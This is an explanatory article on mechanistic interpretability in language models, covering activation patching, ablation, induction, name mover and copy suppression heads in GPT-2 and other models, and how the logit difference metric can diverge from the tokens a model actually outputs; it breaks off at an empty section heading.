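# Copy heads, copy suppression and the logit difference: when a metric misleads about what a language model outputs

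## How does a transformer choose its next token, and how do researchers intervene on it?

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, neural networks that take in text and compute a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers can recognise the effects of some of the models' internal parts, called attention heads. A copy head raises the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text, and a copy suppression head lowers the score of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to trace a model's behaviour to computations inside it, usually measure these heads by the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores of two chosen words. Either the logit difference or the model's output text can change without the other changing.

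### From text to scores

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually a single token that includes the space before it, while a rarer word takes several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every position in the text separately. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this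 running sum the residual stream. At any position, the final state is

final vector = token and position embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

Researchers can talk about one head's contribution because each head's output is a separate term in the sum.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues split each head into two circuits. The query-key circuit settles where the head attends. It compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including it, never a later one, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The output-value circuit settles what the head writes. It multiplies the vector at each attended position by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted total to the residual stream at the current position. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

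h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j)

where x(j) is the vector at position j, A(i, j) is the attention weight from the query-key circuit and W_OV is the output-value matrix. The matrix is the same wherever the head attends, so two positions that attend equally to one earlier token receive the same thing from it. This has some odd consequences. In their small models Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and any such head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs. In a larger model the vectors that a late head reads already carry the results of many earlier components, which makes the two circuits harder to read off the weights, though the division itself still holds.

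After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final state of the residual stream (a step known as layer normalisation) and takes its dot product with each of these vectors. The result for a given token is that token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

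p(token) = e^logit(token) / Σ e^logit, summed over the whole vocabulary

Suppose only three tokens have a real chance of being chosen, with invented logits of 14 for "Mary", 13 for "the" and 11 for "John". Softmax gives them probabilities of roughly 70%, 26% and 4%. Adding the same amount to all the logits would not change these probabilities.

The argmax token is the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, here "Mary". Greedy decoding always outputs it. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in this example it would output "the" about one time in four. Often a temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With either method, each run of the model yields one new token, which the software appends to the text before running the model again.

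### Mary and John

Most of the research on these heads uses one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The indirect object, Mary, appears once and the subject, John, appears twice, so the task can be solved by discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names.

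Every name on that list is a single token in GPT-2, which allows a direct comparison of two logits at the end of the prompt. Models with other vocabularies need some pruning first. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applies the task to EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct, leaves out the names that this model splits into several tokens, and scores the remaining examples by the same measure as the original work:

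logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John"), at the last position of the prompt

The value is positive when the right name scores higher than the wrong one, and anything that raises both names equally cancels out.

The logit lens is one of two common ways to read the residual stream without altering it. It applies the unembedding to the state after an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens that would score highest. The list is a rough guide to what the stream contains at that depth. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may rank lower later, and later layers may depend on information that never appears among the top tokens.

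Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a single component. To estimate one head's own contribution to the logit difference, researchers take the vector that the head adds at the last position and compute its dot product with the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". The result is approximate because the final rescaling depends on the whole sum, and Wang and colleagues note that their dot products leave that scaling out.

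### Activation patching, step by step

Both readings are observations that a head writes in the direction of "Mary", but later layers may add to that output, cancel it or depend on it in other ways. To find out what difference an activation makes, researchers change it and run the rest of the model. The usual technique is activation patching, which overwrites an activation in one run with the same activation from another.

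*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. For IOI, the clean prompt is an ordinary sentence, and the corrupted prompt replaces the second mention of the subject with the other name. In the running example, the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer is now "John". The corrupted prompt is still a normal sentence of the same kind, and it has the same number of tokens as the clean prompt, so positions line up. The numbers below are again invented.

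1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves the output of every head. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered sentence. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.5.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered sentence again, but the researcher replaces the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual from the changed stream. The logit difference comes out at −1.4.

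The patch has moved the gap by 2.1 out of a possible 7. Zhang and Nanda express this as a share,

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which is 0.3 here. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and a value of 1 that it brought back the full clean gap. The researcher then repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean.

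Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting an activation saved from the corrupted sentence into the clean run and checking whether the logit difference falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the first direction denoising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a behaviour depends on two heads together, noising finds both because corrupting either one does damage, but denoising finds neither because restoring one alone has no effect. If either head is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Denoising a late component also brings in whatever earlier components had passed to it, so the patch can restore the whole behaviour even though earlier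 components did much of the computation.

The components a patch can reveal also depend on how the two prompts differ. Exchanging the repeated name, as above, tests for anything that tracks which person is the indirect object. If the corrupted sentence has "Charlie" giving the drink, no name occurs twice, and the patch detects components that respond to the repetition itself. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" while John remains the giver isolates components that carry the identity of the name. By design, patching does not reveal components that respond identically to both prompts, such as those that register that the text is English.

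Wang and colleagues patched four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. While the model processed ordinary IOI sentences, they replaced the outputs of all four heads at once with the outputs those heads produce when the two people swap roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, almost a full reversal, although the prompts had not changed.

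### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, whereas patching usually swaps one specific piece of information for another. The missing output still has to be replaced with something, and three kinds of ablation differ in what they use.

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. It is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value that the head may never produce in normal use, and later layers may rely on the head's typical output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

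Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps what is common to those texts and removes what varies between them, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because every IOI sentence contains a repeated name and averaging over those would have preserved the signal that a name repeats. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

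Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. It is the same operation as noising, and the choice of name mostly reflects habit. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between matched prompts to zero or mean ablation, partly because real activations tend to keep the model closer to its normal operating range. Any of these replacements can still disturb the model in ways unrelated to the head's ordinary role.

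### A gap between two scores and a choice among 50,257

These experiments typically report a change in the logit difference, which compares two tokens, but the model chooses its next token from the entire vocabulary. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined the decoded text instead. With greedy decoding on 300 IOI prompts, the same model produced the right name on 79.7% of them, and it failed on 42 of the 45 prompts whose object was "the keys". The 99.3% figure comes from comparing two names and the 79.7% figure from the model's output, but the two studies also used different prompts, so the gap between the figures doesn't isolate the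 effect of the metric.

A score based on only two names can also fail to track the model's general ability to predict text. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya (2026) followed the Pythia models through training and found an early period in which they favoured the repeated name, so their accuracy in the two-way choice fell below one half. Over the same period, their loss (the penalty for poor predictions) on a fixed sample of text kept falling.

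In the invented example from earlier, the logits are 14 for "Mary", 13 for "the" and 11 for "John". An intervention that raises "John" to 13 shrinks the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 1, but greedy decoding still outputs "Mary". If an intervention instead raises "the" to 15, the logit difference stays at 3, but greedy decoding now outputs "the". The first intervention has a metric-level effect, which is a change in a chosen score, and the second causes a realised output change, which is a change in the token the model produces. Published results on copy heads and copy suppression heads mostly show metric-level effects.

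## What do copy heads and copy suppression heads do?

Copy heads and copy suppression heads both attend to an earlier token, and a head's output-value circuit determines whether the head raises or lowers that token's logit. The best-known copy heads are induction heads and name mover heads. Induction heads continue any sequence that has occurred before. Name mover heads, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, copy "Mary" to the output in the Mary and John task.

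### Induction heads

An induction head raises the logit of token B if B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", then "on", then the rest of the sentence. The rule applies to any A and B, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in the training data.

One head cannot do this alone, because an attention weight depends only on the vectors at the two positions it connects, and the embedding of B contains no information about the token before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that can do it together. The earlier head copies the identity of each token into the next position, so B's position records that A came before it. When A appears again, the later head attends to B's position and raises the logit of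 B. Single-layer models have no induction heads because they have no earlier layer to copy this information.

*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) separates two things the later head does. The head attends to the right position (prefix matching), and it raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does both when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens. On ordinary text, a simpler head might attend to any earlier word that would fit well in the sentence, and random tokens rule that out.

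Real induction heads do somewhat more than the two-token rule describes. Olsson and colleagues include a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who replaced the attention patterns of such heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. He then measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head could be avoided by using the idealised pattern instead. For the earlier head, strict attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and adding a rule that matched two preceding tokens instead of one recovered another 10%.

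To find induction heads in a large model, researchers compute a score for every head. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, fed each model a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens followed by the same sequence again, and calculated

induction score = 1/(N − 1) · Σ A(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. With a sequence of only four tokens, the input would be A B C D A B C D. The second A stands at position 5, and the formula counts its attention to position 2, where B followed A the first time. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1.

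High scores are common in models of many sizes. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a head that attends at random. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. These numbers are hard to reconcile with those of Bajaj and colleagues, whose average score is 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.54 for Mistral-7B, because the measures are nearly the same and the two Llama models are closely related. It is therefore safer to compare heads within one study than across studies.

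The prefix-matching score also measures only attention. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* treats a high score as enough to identify an induction head, on the grounds that many other heads copy but only induction heads score high on prefix matching. But in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues had found a few heads that match prefixes well and lower the logit of the token they attend to, and the score alone cannot distinguish these from induction heads.

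Removing induction heads weakens copying, but more in some models than in others. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had come after it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the average probability fell from 4.3% with the top induction head removed to 1.4% with the top 100 removed. This doesn't show how often the model's output changed. *Reading Without a Reader* found that ablating the top induction head damaged copying significantly in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect in the GPT-2 family was weak or not significant. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP block in the same layer did more damage than ablating the head.

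### Name mover heads and their opposites

Name mover heads use a different way to find the token they copy. In the Mary and John task, "John gave a drink to" doesn't appear earlier in the text, so the model has no previous occurrence to continue. Heads in layers 7 and 8 steer attention away from the repeated name, so the name mover heads attend most to "Mary" and copy it to the last position.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced only what it sends directly to the output with what it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Replacement caused a large drop for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. Other papers call them L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention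 on the right name. The more attention one of them gave a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

A head could behave this way on IOI sentences without copying names in general. To check, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. The copy score is the share of trials in which the name's logit is among the five highest. All three name mover heads score above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

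The same search found two heads with the opposite effect, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues named negative name mover heads. Replacing their direct output raised the logit difference by a large amount, so these heads normally lower it. They attend to names much like the name mover heads do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

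Judged only on IOI sentences, these heads look like a defect because they lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer, though not by enough to displace it as the model's top prediction. Head 10.7 looks different on ordinary text, but the evidence for this depends on reading the head's weights directly.

### Reading copying from a head's weights

The copy score runs a sample of names through the output-value matrix. The same calculation over the entire vocabulary produces a table,

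M = W_U · W_OV · W_E

where W_E holds the embedding of every token, W_OV is the head's output-value matrix and W_U is the unembedding. For GPT-2 the table has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each column belongs to one attended token and lists the amounts that the head would add to every logit in the vocabulary if it attended to that token alone. The entry on the diagonal is the token's effect on its own logit.

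Suppose the column for "love" holds +4 in the row for "love" and values near zero in most other rows. Then the head copies "love". If the diagonal entry is −4 instead, the head suppresses "love". A head is a copy head, whatever text it reads, if most of its diagonal entries are large and positive, and a suppression head if most of them are the most negative entries in their columns.

Researchers also summarize the table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, and the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal. Mostly positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, since a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

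The weights show what a head would do to each token without requiring a choice of prompts, but the table assumes that the position contains information about only one token and that the head attends to nothing else. It also needs a realistic embedding. In GPT-2 small, later heads read a token's identity mostly from the output of the first MLP layer and hardly at all from the original embedding. Deleting the original embedding just after that layer even lowers the model's average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The analysis of head 10.7 therefore uses the MLP output, called the effective embedding, in place of W_E.

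### Copy suppression in three steps

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied head 10.7 (L10H7) on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They start with the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war".

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. Here they predict "love", which would give "All's fair in love and love".
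2. **Attention.** L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love", because "love" is what the residual stream currently predicts.
3. **Suppression.** The head writes against the unembedding direction of "love" and so lowers its logit. The probability this frees goes to other tokens, including "war".

A copy suppression head differs in its attention step from a head that simply discourages repetition. L10H7, for example, responds to a token that the earlier layers are already promoting. If those layers stop promoting it, the head suppresses it less. This effect is one source of the self-repair that complicates ablation experiments.

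McDougall and colleagues first checked whether this describes the head's largest effects. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that mean ablation of L10H7 harmed most, which together account for half of the head's benefit to the model's loss. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step: a token from the text was among the top ten predictions at the head's input, it was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three. In one, the text had mentioned "Adobe users" who picked "easy-to-guess" passwords. Earlier layers predicted a second "Adobe", and L10H7 suppressed it in favour of "passwords".

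Suppression often spreads to related tokens. After "America's private prisons", L10H7 attends to "prisons" but suppresses "prison" most. On OpenWebText, in 42% of the cases where L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as a plural, another form of the same verb or the same word with a capital letter. A score that tracks only one token would miss some of this suppression.

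### The weight evidence for L10H7

McDougall and colleagues computed the output-value circuit's table for L10H7. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of the 50,257 values in its column. For 98.86%, it is in the lowest 5%. The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their". In real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

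This covers suppression but not attention, for which McDougall and colleagues built a second table from the query-key circuit. Each row represents a token the model might be predicting, using its unembedding vector, and each column represents a token that might be in the text, using its effective embedding. Each entry measures how strongly the two match. If L10H7 attends to whatever token the model is about to repeat, the largest value in each row should lie on the diagonal, and it does for 95.72% of tokens.

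GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might just match similar vectors. In that case, a position holding "love" would attend to other positions holding "love" regardless of any prediction. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted token's unembedding vector with its effective embedding. The diagonal entries then stood out far less, which suggests that the head responds to predictions rather than to identical words.

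The query-key result is still the weaker half of the weight evidence, because a real residual stream contains much more than one unembedding vector, and some of the rest also affects the head's attention. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the head's input to the single direction of the relevant prediction, the head's attention to the important tokens fell in many cases. They do not know what the rest of the input represents.

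### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To estimate how much of L10H7's total effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They needed this experiment because the head's weights only show that it can suppress copying, and a frequency count only shows that it often does. They call their two-part method copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

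The output part of CSPA takes the vector that the head writes for each token it attends to and keeps only the component along that token's own unembedding direction, and only if this component lowers the token's logit. The attention part keeps these contributions only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the residual stream most strongly predicts at the current position. CSPA replaces the contributions from all other tokens with the average contribution. In "All's fair in love and", the head can still lower the logit for "love" when it attends to "love", but it loses almost all its other effects.

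McDougall and colleagues then compare the model's predictions with and without the ablation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(t) · log(π(t) / π′(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary

where π is the original probability distribution and π′ the one after the ablation. The value is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. For scale, they also mean-ablate the head's whole direct contribution to the output. The share explained is

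effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

with both divergences averaged over OpenWebText. If mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.020 and CSPA moved them by 0.005 (invented numbers), copy suppression would account for 75% of the head's effect. The measured result is 76.9%. On the 1% of predictions where mean ablation has the largest effect, it is 88.1%.

The figure depends heavily on the measure and on how strict the ablation is.

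| What the ablation keeps | Measure | Share of L10H7's effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression (output and attention parts) | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Output part applied alone | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Attention part applied alone | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Copy suppression (both parts) | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression (both parts) | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
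| Attention computed only from the predicted token's direction | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and fitted corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The 45% comes from counting helpful and harmful changes without letting them cancel. L10H7 makes the right token less likely on almost as many predictions as it makes it more likely, and copy suppression describes many of the smaller cases poorly. For the much stricter test in the last two rows, McDougall and colleagues left the output side unchanged but rebuilt the head's attention using only the strength of each prediction and the identity of the tokens in the text.

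The method also gives high values for heads that do something else. L10H7 scores highest among the heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers, but each part of CSPA recovers more than half of the effect for many others, so zero is not the right baseline for the 76.9% result. Together with the weight evidence and the sampled cases, the result is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main activity on ordinary text, but the claim that it makes up "at least 76.9%" of the head's role is more precise than the evidence supports.

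KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, so it would register a rise in the probability of "the" that a comparison of "Mary" with "John" cannot show. But the size of the divergence does not show whether the top token has changed. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 40% and 39% and an intervention swaps them, the divergence is only about 0.00025, but greedy decoding outputs a different token. If the top token falls from 99% to 60% and its only rival rises from 1% to 40%, the divergence is about 0.46, but greedy decoding outputs the same token. Explaining a given share of the KL divergence therefore does not mean explaining the same share of the model's outputs.

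### Anti-induction and the evidence from other models

Copy suppression may explain why Olsson and colleagues found prefix-matching heads with negative copying, which they left unexplained. On a repeated sequence, induction heads predict the next token from its first appearance. A copy suppression head in a later layer then attends back to that token and lowers its logit. The head appears to do the reverse of induction when studied only on repeated random tokens, and McDougall and colleagues call such heads anti-induction heads. If researchers looked only at IOI sentences, the same head would appear to work against the name mover heads.

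McDougall and colleagues scored heads from the GPT, Pythia and SoLU model families on both tasks by how much each head directly lowers the correct token's logit. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores correlate strongly, which they take as a sign that one general mechanism produces both behaviours. However, the correlation leaves out heads that suppress on only one task, and when they later compared repeated sequences with ordinary text, they found some heads that suppress on only one of the two. A shared mechanism seems likely for heads like L10H7, but it is less certain that it extends to every head with a negative score.

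There is less evidence for other models. A preprint of the study, also titled *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), has the same headline figures for L10H7 as the published version, including the 84.70%, 95.72% and 76.9%. But only the preprint reports the query-key test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, where the two heads that stood out most were among the three that lower the right name most on IOI. The preprint also mentions copy suppression in the Pythia models and describes it as weaker there.

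The published version adds the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Some of their heads suppress copying on ordinary text, but each has a much smaller direct effect than in the older models. McDougall and colleagues have no mechanistic account of copy suppression in the larger models, but they suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across those heads. On IOI sentences, the Llama-2 heads do not divide into name movers and opponents, so the classification of heads from GPT-2 small does not apply to them.

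More recently, Dahiya looked for suppressing heads in three fully trained Pythia models. Dahiya mean-ablated each head in turn and selected the one whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect along the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 |
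| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 |

The three Pythia heads attend to the repeated name, "John", and lower its logit, as a copy suppression head would. Because "John" is the wrong answer, this increases the logit difference, while L10H7 decreases it by lowering the logit of "Mary". The sign of a head's effect on the logit difference therefore depends on which name it suppresses. A search for heads that help the correct name, like Dahiya's, would miss L10H7, and a search for heads that hurt it would miss all three Pythia heads.

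### Calibration and theories of origin

Most attention heads make a model's predictions more concentrated, but L10H7 and the other negative heads in GPT-2 small make them more spread out. McDougall and colleagues asked whether this improves the model's calibration, the match between the probabilities it assigns and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a prediction 70% probability. The researchers plotted accuracy against predicted probability, subtracted the line of perfect calibration and compared the remaining curve with that of a model that is always completely certain. The resulting score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for the always-certain one.

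By this score, L10H7 reduces overconfidence more than any other head, while most heads increase it. In the paper's figure and abstract, the head reduces overconfidence and improves calibration, but according to a sentence in the appendix, removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should raise the model's confidence. The figure fits the mechanism better, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

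Such heads may form because they improve calibration. Wang and colleagues had already guessed that negative name mover heads let the model "hedge" against high-loss mistakes. Once a token's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is right, and adds to the loss if it is wrong. Training would then favour a head that reduces the model's confidence where it is highest. McDougall and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that the heads might have formed for another reason, with better calibration as a side effect.

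One alternative explanation is that suppression heads correct excessive copying by earlier components. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text, so these components may learn to repeat them too readily, which would produce errors such as "All's fair in love and love." McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether suppression heads appear in training at the same time as copying. Dahiya found that in the Pythia models, harmful copying comes first and suppression develops later. This order is consistent with the correction explanation but does not rule out the theory based on confidence.

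Suppression heads might also form to cancel an effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding stays in the residual stream and raises that token's own logit, so the model is initially biased toward repeating the token it has just read. This could explain why the strongest examples that McDougall and colleagues found are in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT models, all of which use one matrix for both. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and also have suppression heads.

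L10H7 does not suppress function words, but this does not help to choose between the theories. Words like "of" and "the" have short unembedding vectors, which may make predictions of them less confident and leaves little automatic repetition to cancel. One appearance of "the" also does not make another more likely, so copying it in early components would not improve predictions. Even if we knew which theory describes the trained head, we might not know why it formed. McDougall and colleagues note that a head can form for one reason and later reduce the loss mainly in another way, and that this head may have started suppressing related words only after it formed.

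## What does a logit difference measure, and what does it leave out?

The logit difference compares only two tokens, and it equals the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, which follows from the softmax formula.

### The denominator cancels

Write Z for the softmax denominator, the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. The log probability of any token is then

log p(token) = logit(token) − log Z

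Z depends on every logit in the vocabulary, but it is the same number for "Mary" and "John", because both probabilities come from the same position in the same run. Subtracting one log probability from the other removes it:

log p("Mary") − log p("John") = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A difference of 3 means that "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". This holds whether the two names together have 90% of the probability or 1% of it.

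*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, reaches the same result from the training loss. The loss on a token is −log p, so a positive gap means the loss would be smaller if the right token came next than if the wrong one did.

Companies that sell access to closed models reveal at most the log probabilities of a few likely tokens. You can't recover a single logit from these without knowing Z, but Z cancels when you subtract one log probability from another, which gives the logit difference exactly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare eleven open and closed models on yes-or-no questions. The models' logit differences agreed fairly well from question to question, with a median r² of 0.72 between pairs of models. When the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt, the resulting changes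 in the logit difference agreed less well, with a median r² of 0.45. Two models can therefore have similar logit differences but depend on different parts of the prompt.

### What moves the gap

Each logit is the dot product of the final, rescaled vector z with the token's unembedding vector u, so the gap is a dot product too:

logit difference = z · (u("Mary") − u("John"))

Direct logit attribution relies on this to divide the gap into one contribution from each component. Only the part of a contribution that lies along the direction u("Mary") − u("John") counts, so a head can write a large vector at right angles to that direction without changing the gap.

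The division is exact only if the rescaling stays fixed. Chlenski and colleagues split the effect of an intervention into a direct part, the change itself at the original scale, and an indirect part, which arises because the intervention changes the vector's length and so rescales everything else in it. An intervention that added nothing along the difference direction but doubled the vector's length would halve the logit difference. The indirect part was small in the two open models they plot as representative.

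The logit difference doesn't change when the logits of both names rise or fall by the same amount, and it doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Mary", 7 for "John" and 8 for "the", and all other tokens have negligible probability. The difference is 3, and greedy decoding outputs "Mary". If an intervention lowers the logits of both names by 2.5, to 7.5 and 4.5, the difference is still 3 and "Mary" is still about 20 times as probable as "John", but greedy decoding outputs "the".

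The gap also does not show which of its two terms has moved. If the logits are 7.5 for "Mary", 4.5 for "John" and 8 for "the", a head could widen the gap from 3 to 4 by either raising "Mary" by 1 or lowering "John" by 1. Raising "Mary" to 8.5 changes the output because it puts "Mary" ahead of "the", but lowering "John" leaves the output unchanged because "the" still has the highest logit.

Something close to this happens in OLMoE 1B-7B, an open model that uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for any one token. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran 500 IOI prompts through it. The average logit difference was 3.95, and the right name outscored the wrong one on 99.6% of the prompts. But the right name was the argmax token on only 58.6%, because function words or punctuation ranked above both names on about 41%. Pythia 1B looks equally good at the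 task by logit difference, with an average of 4.00, but its argmax token was the right name on 90.4% of the prompts.

These numbers come from a single-author preprint. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on just 57% of prompts, which is hard to believe because the original IOI study found 99.3%. The two studies used very similar templates, so the difference probably comes from how Xu ran GPT-2 small. This doesn't directly affect the OLMoE figures, but it is a reason to replicate them.

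### Why researchers use it anyway

Researchers accept most of these omissions on purpose. Zhang and Nanda describe an attention head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't help choose between "Mary" and "John", which is the choice the IOI task is meant to isolate. Its effect cancels in the logit difference. Researchers who measured only the logit or probability of "Mary" would count the head as part of the mechanism. The logit difference excludes this head and leaves out "the" in the example above for the same reason, which is that it depends only on the gap between the two names' logits.

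Additivity is another advantage. *IG-Lens* (2026) explains that direct logit attribution divides a logit into contributions that add up, but can't do the same for a probability because softmax is strongly nonlinear. Heimersheim and Nanda go further and argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer. Components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but it can't easily multiply that difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points. They imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. This adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, but the effect on probability depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Raising one logit by 2, with the others fixed, can take a token's probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 15% to 57%.

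The logit difference is also continuous, so it can measure partial contributions. Usually many heads contribute to an answer and few decide it alone. If a researcher only records whether the right name ranks first, most of these heads appear to do nothing, and one may appear to do everything because it happens to move the name into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer changes only around layer 15, where its logit passes those of the last competing tokens. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability, which then has almost no room to rise further.

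Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures mainly for exploratory patching, in which researchers test components one at a time to find out which might matter. They accept accuracy, a discrete measure, as a good fit for confirmatory patching, in which researchers test a finished hypothesis about a whole set of components, and they grant that accuracy is in some sense what people care about. The best-known argument for the logit difference is therefore about how to search for heads, and it doesn't justify treating a change in the logit difference as a change in the output.

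### The experiments against probability

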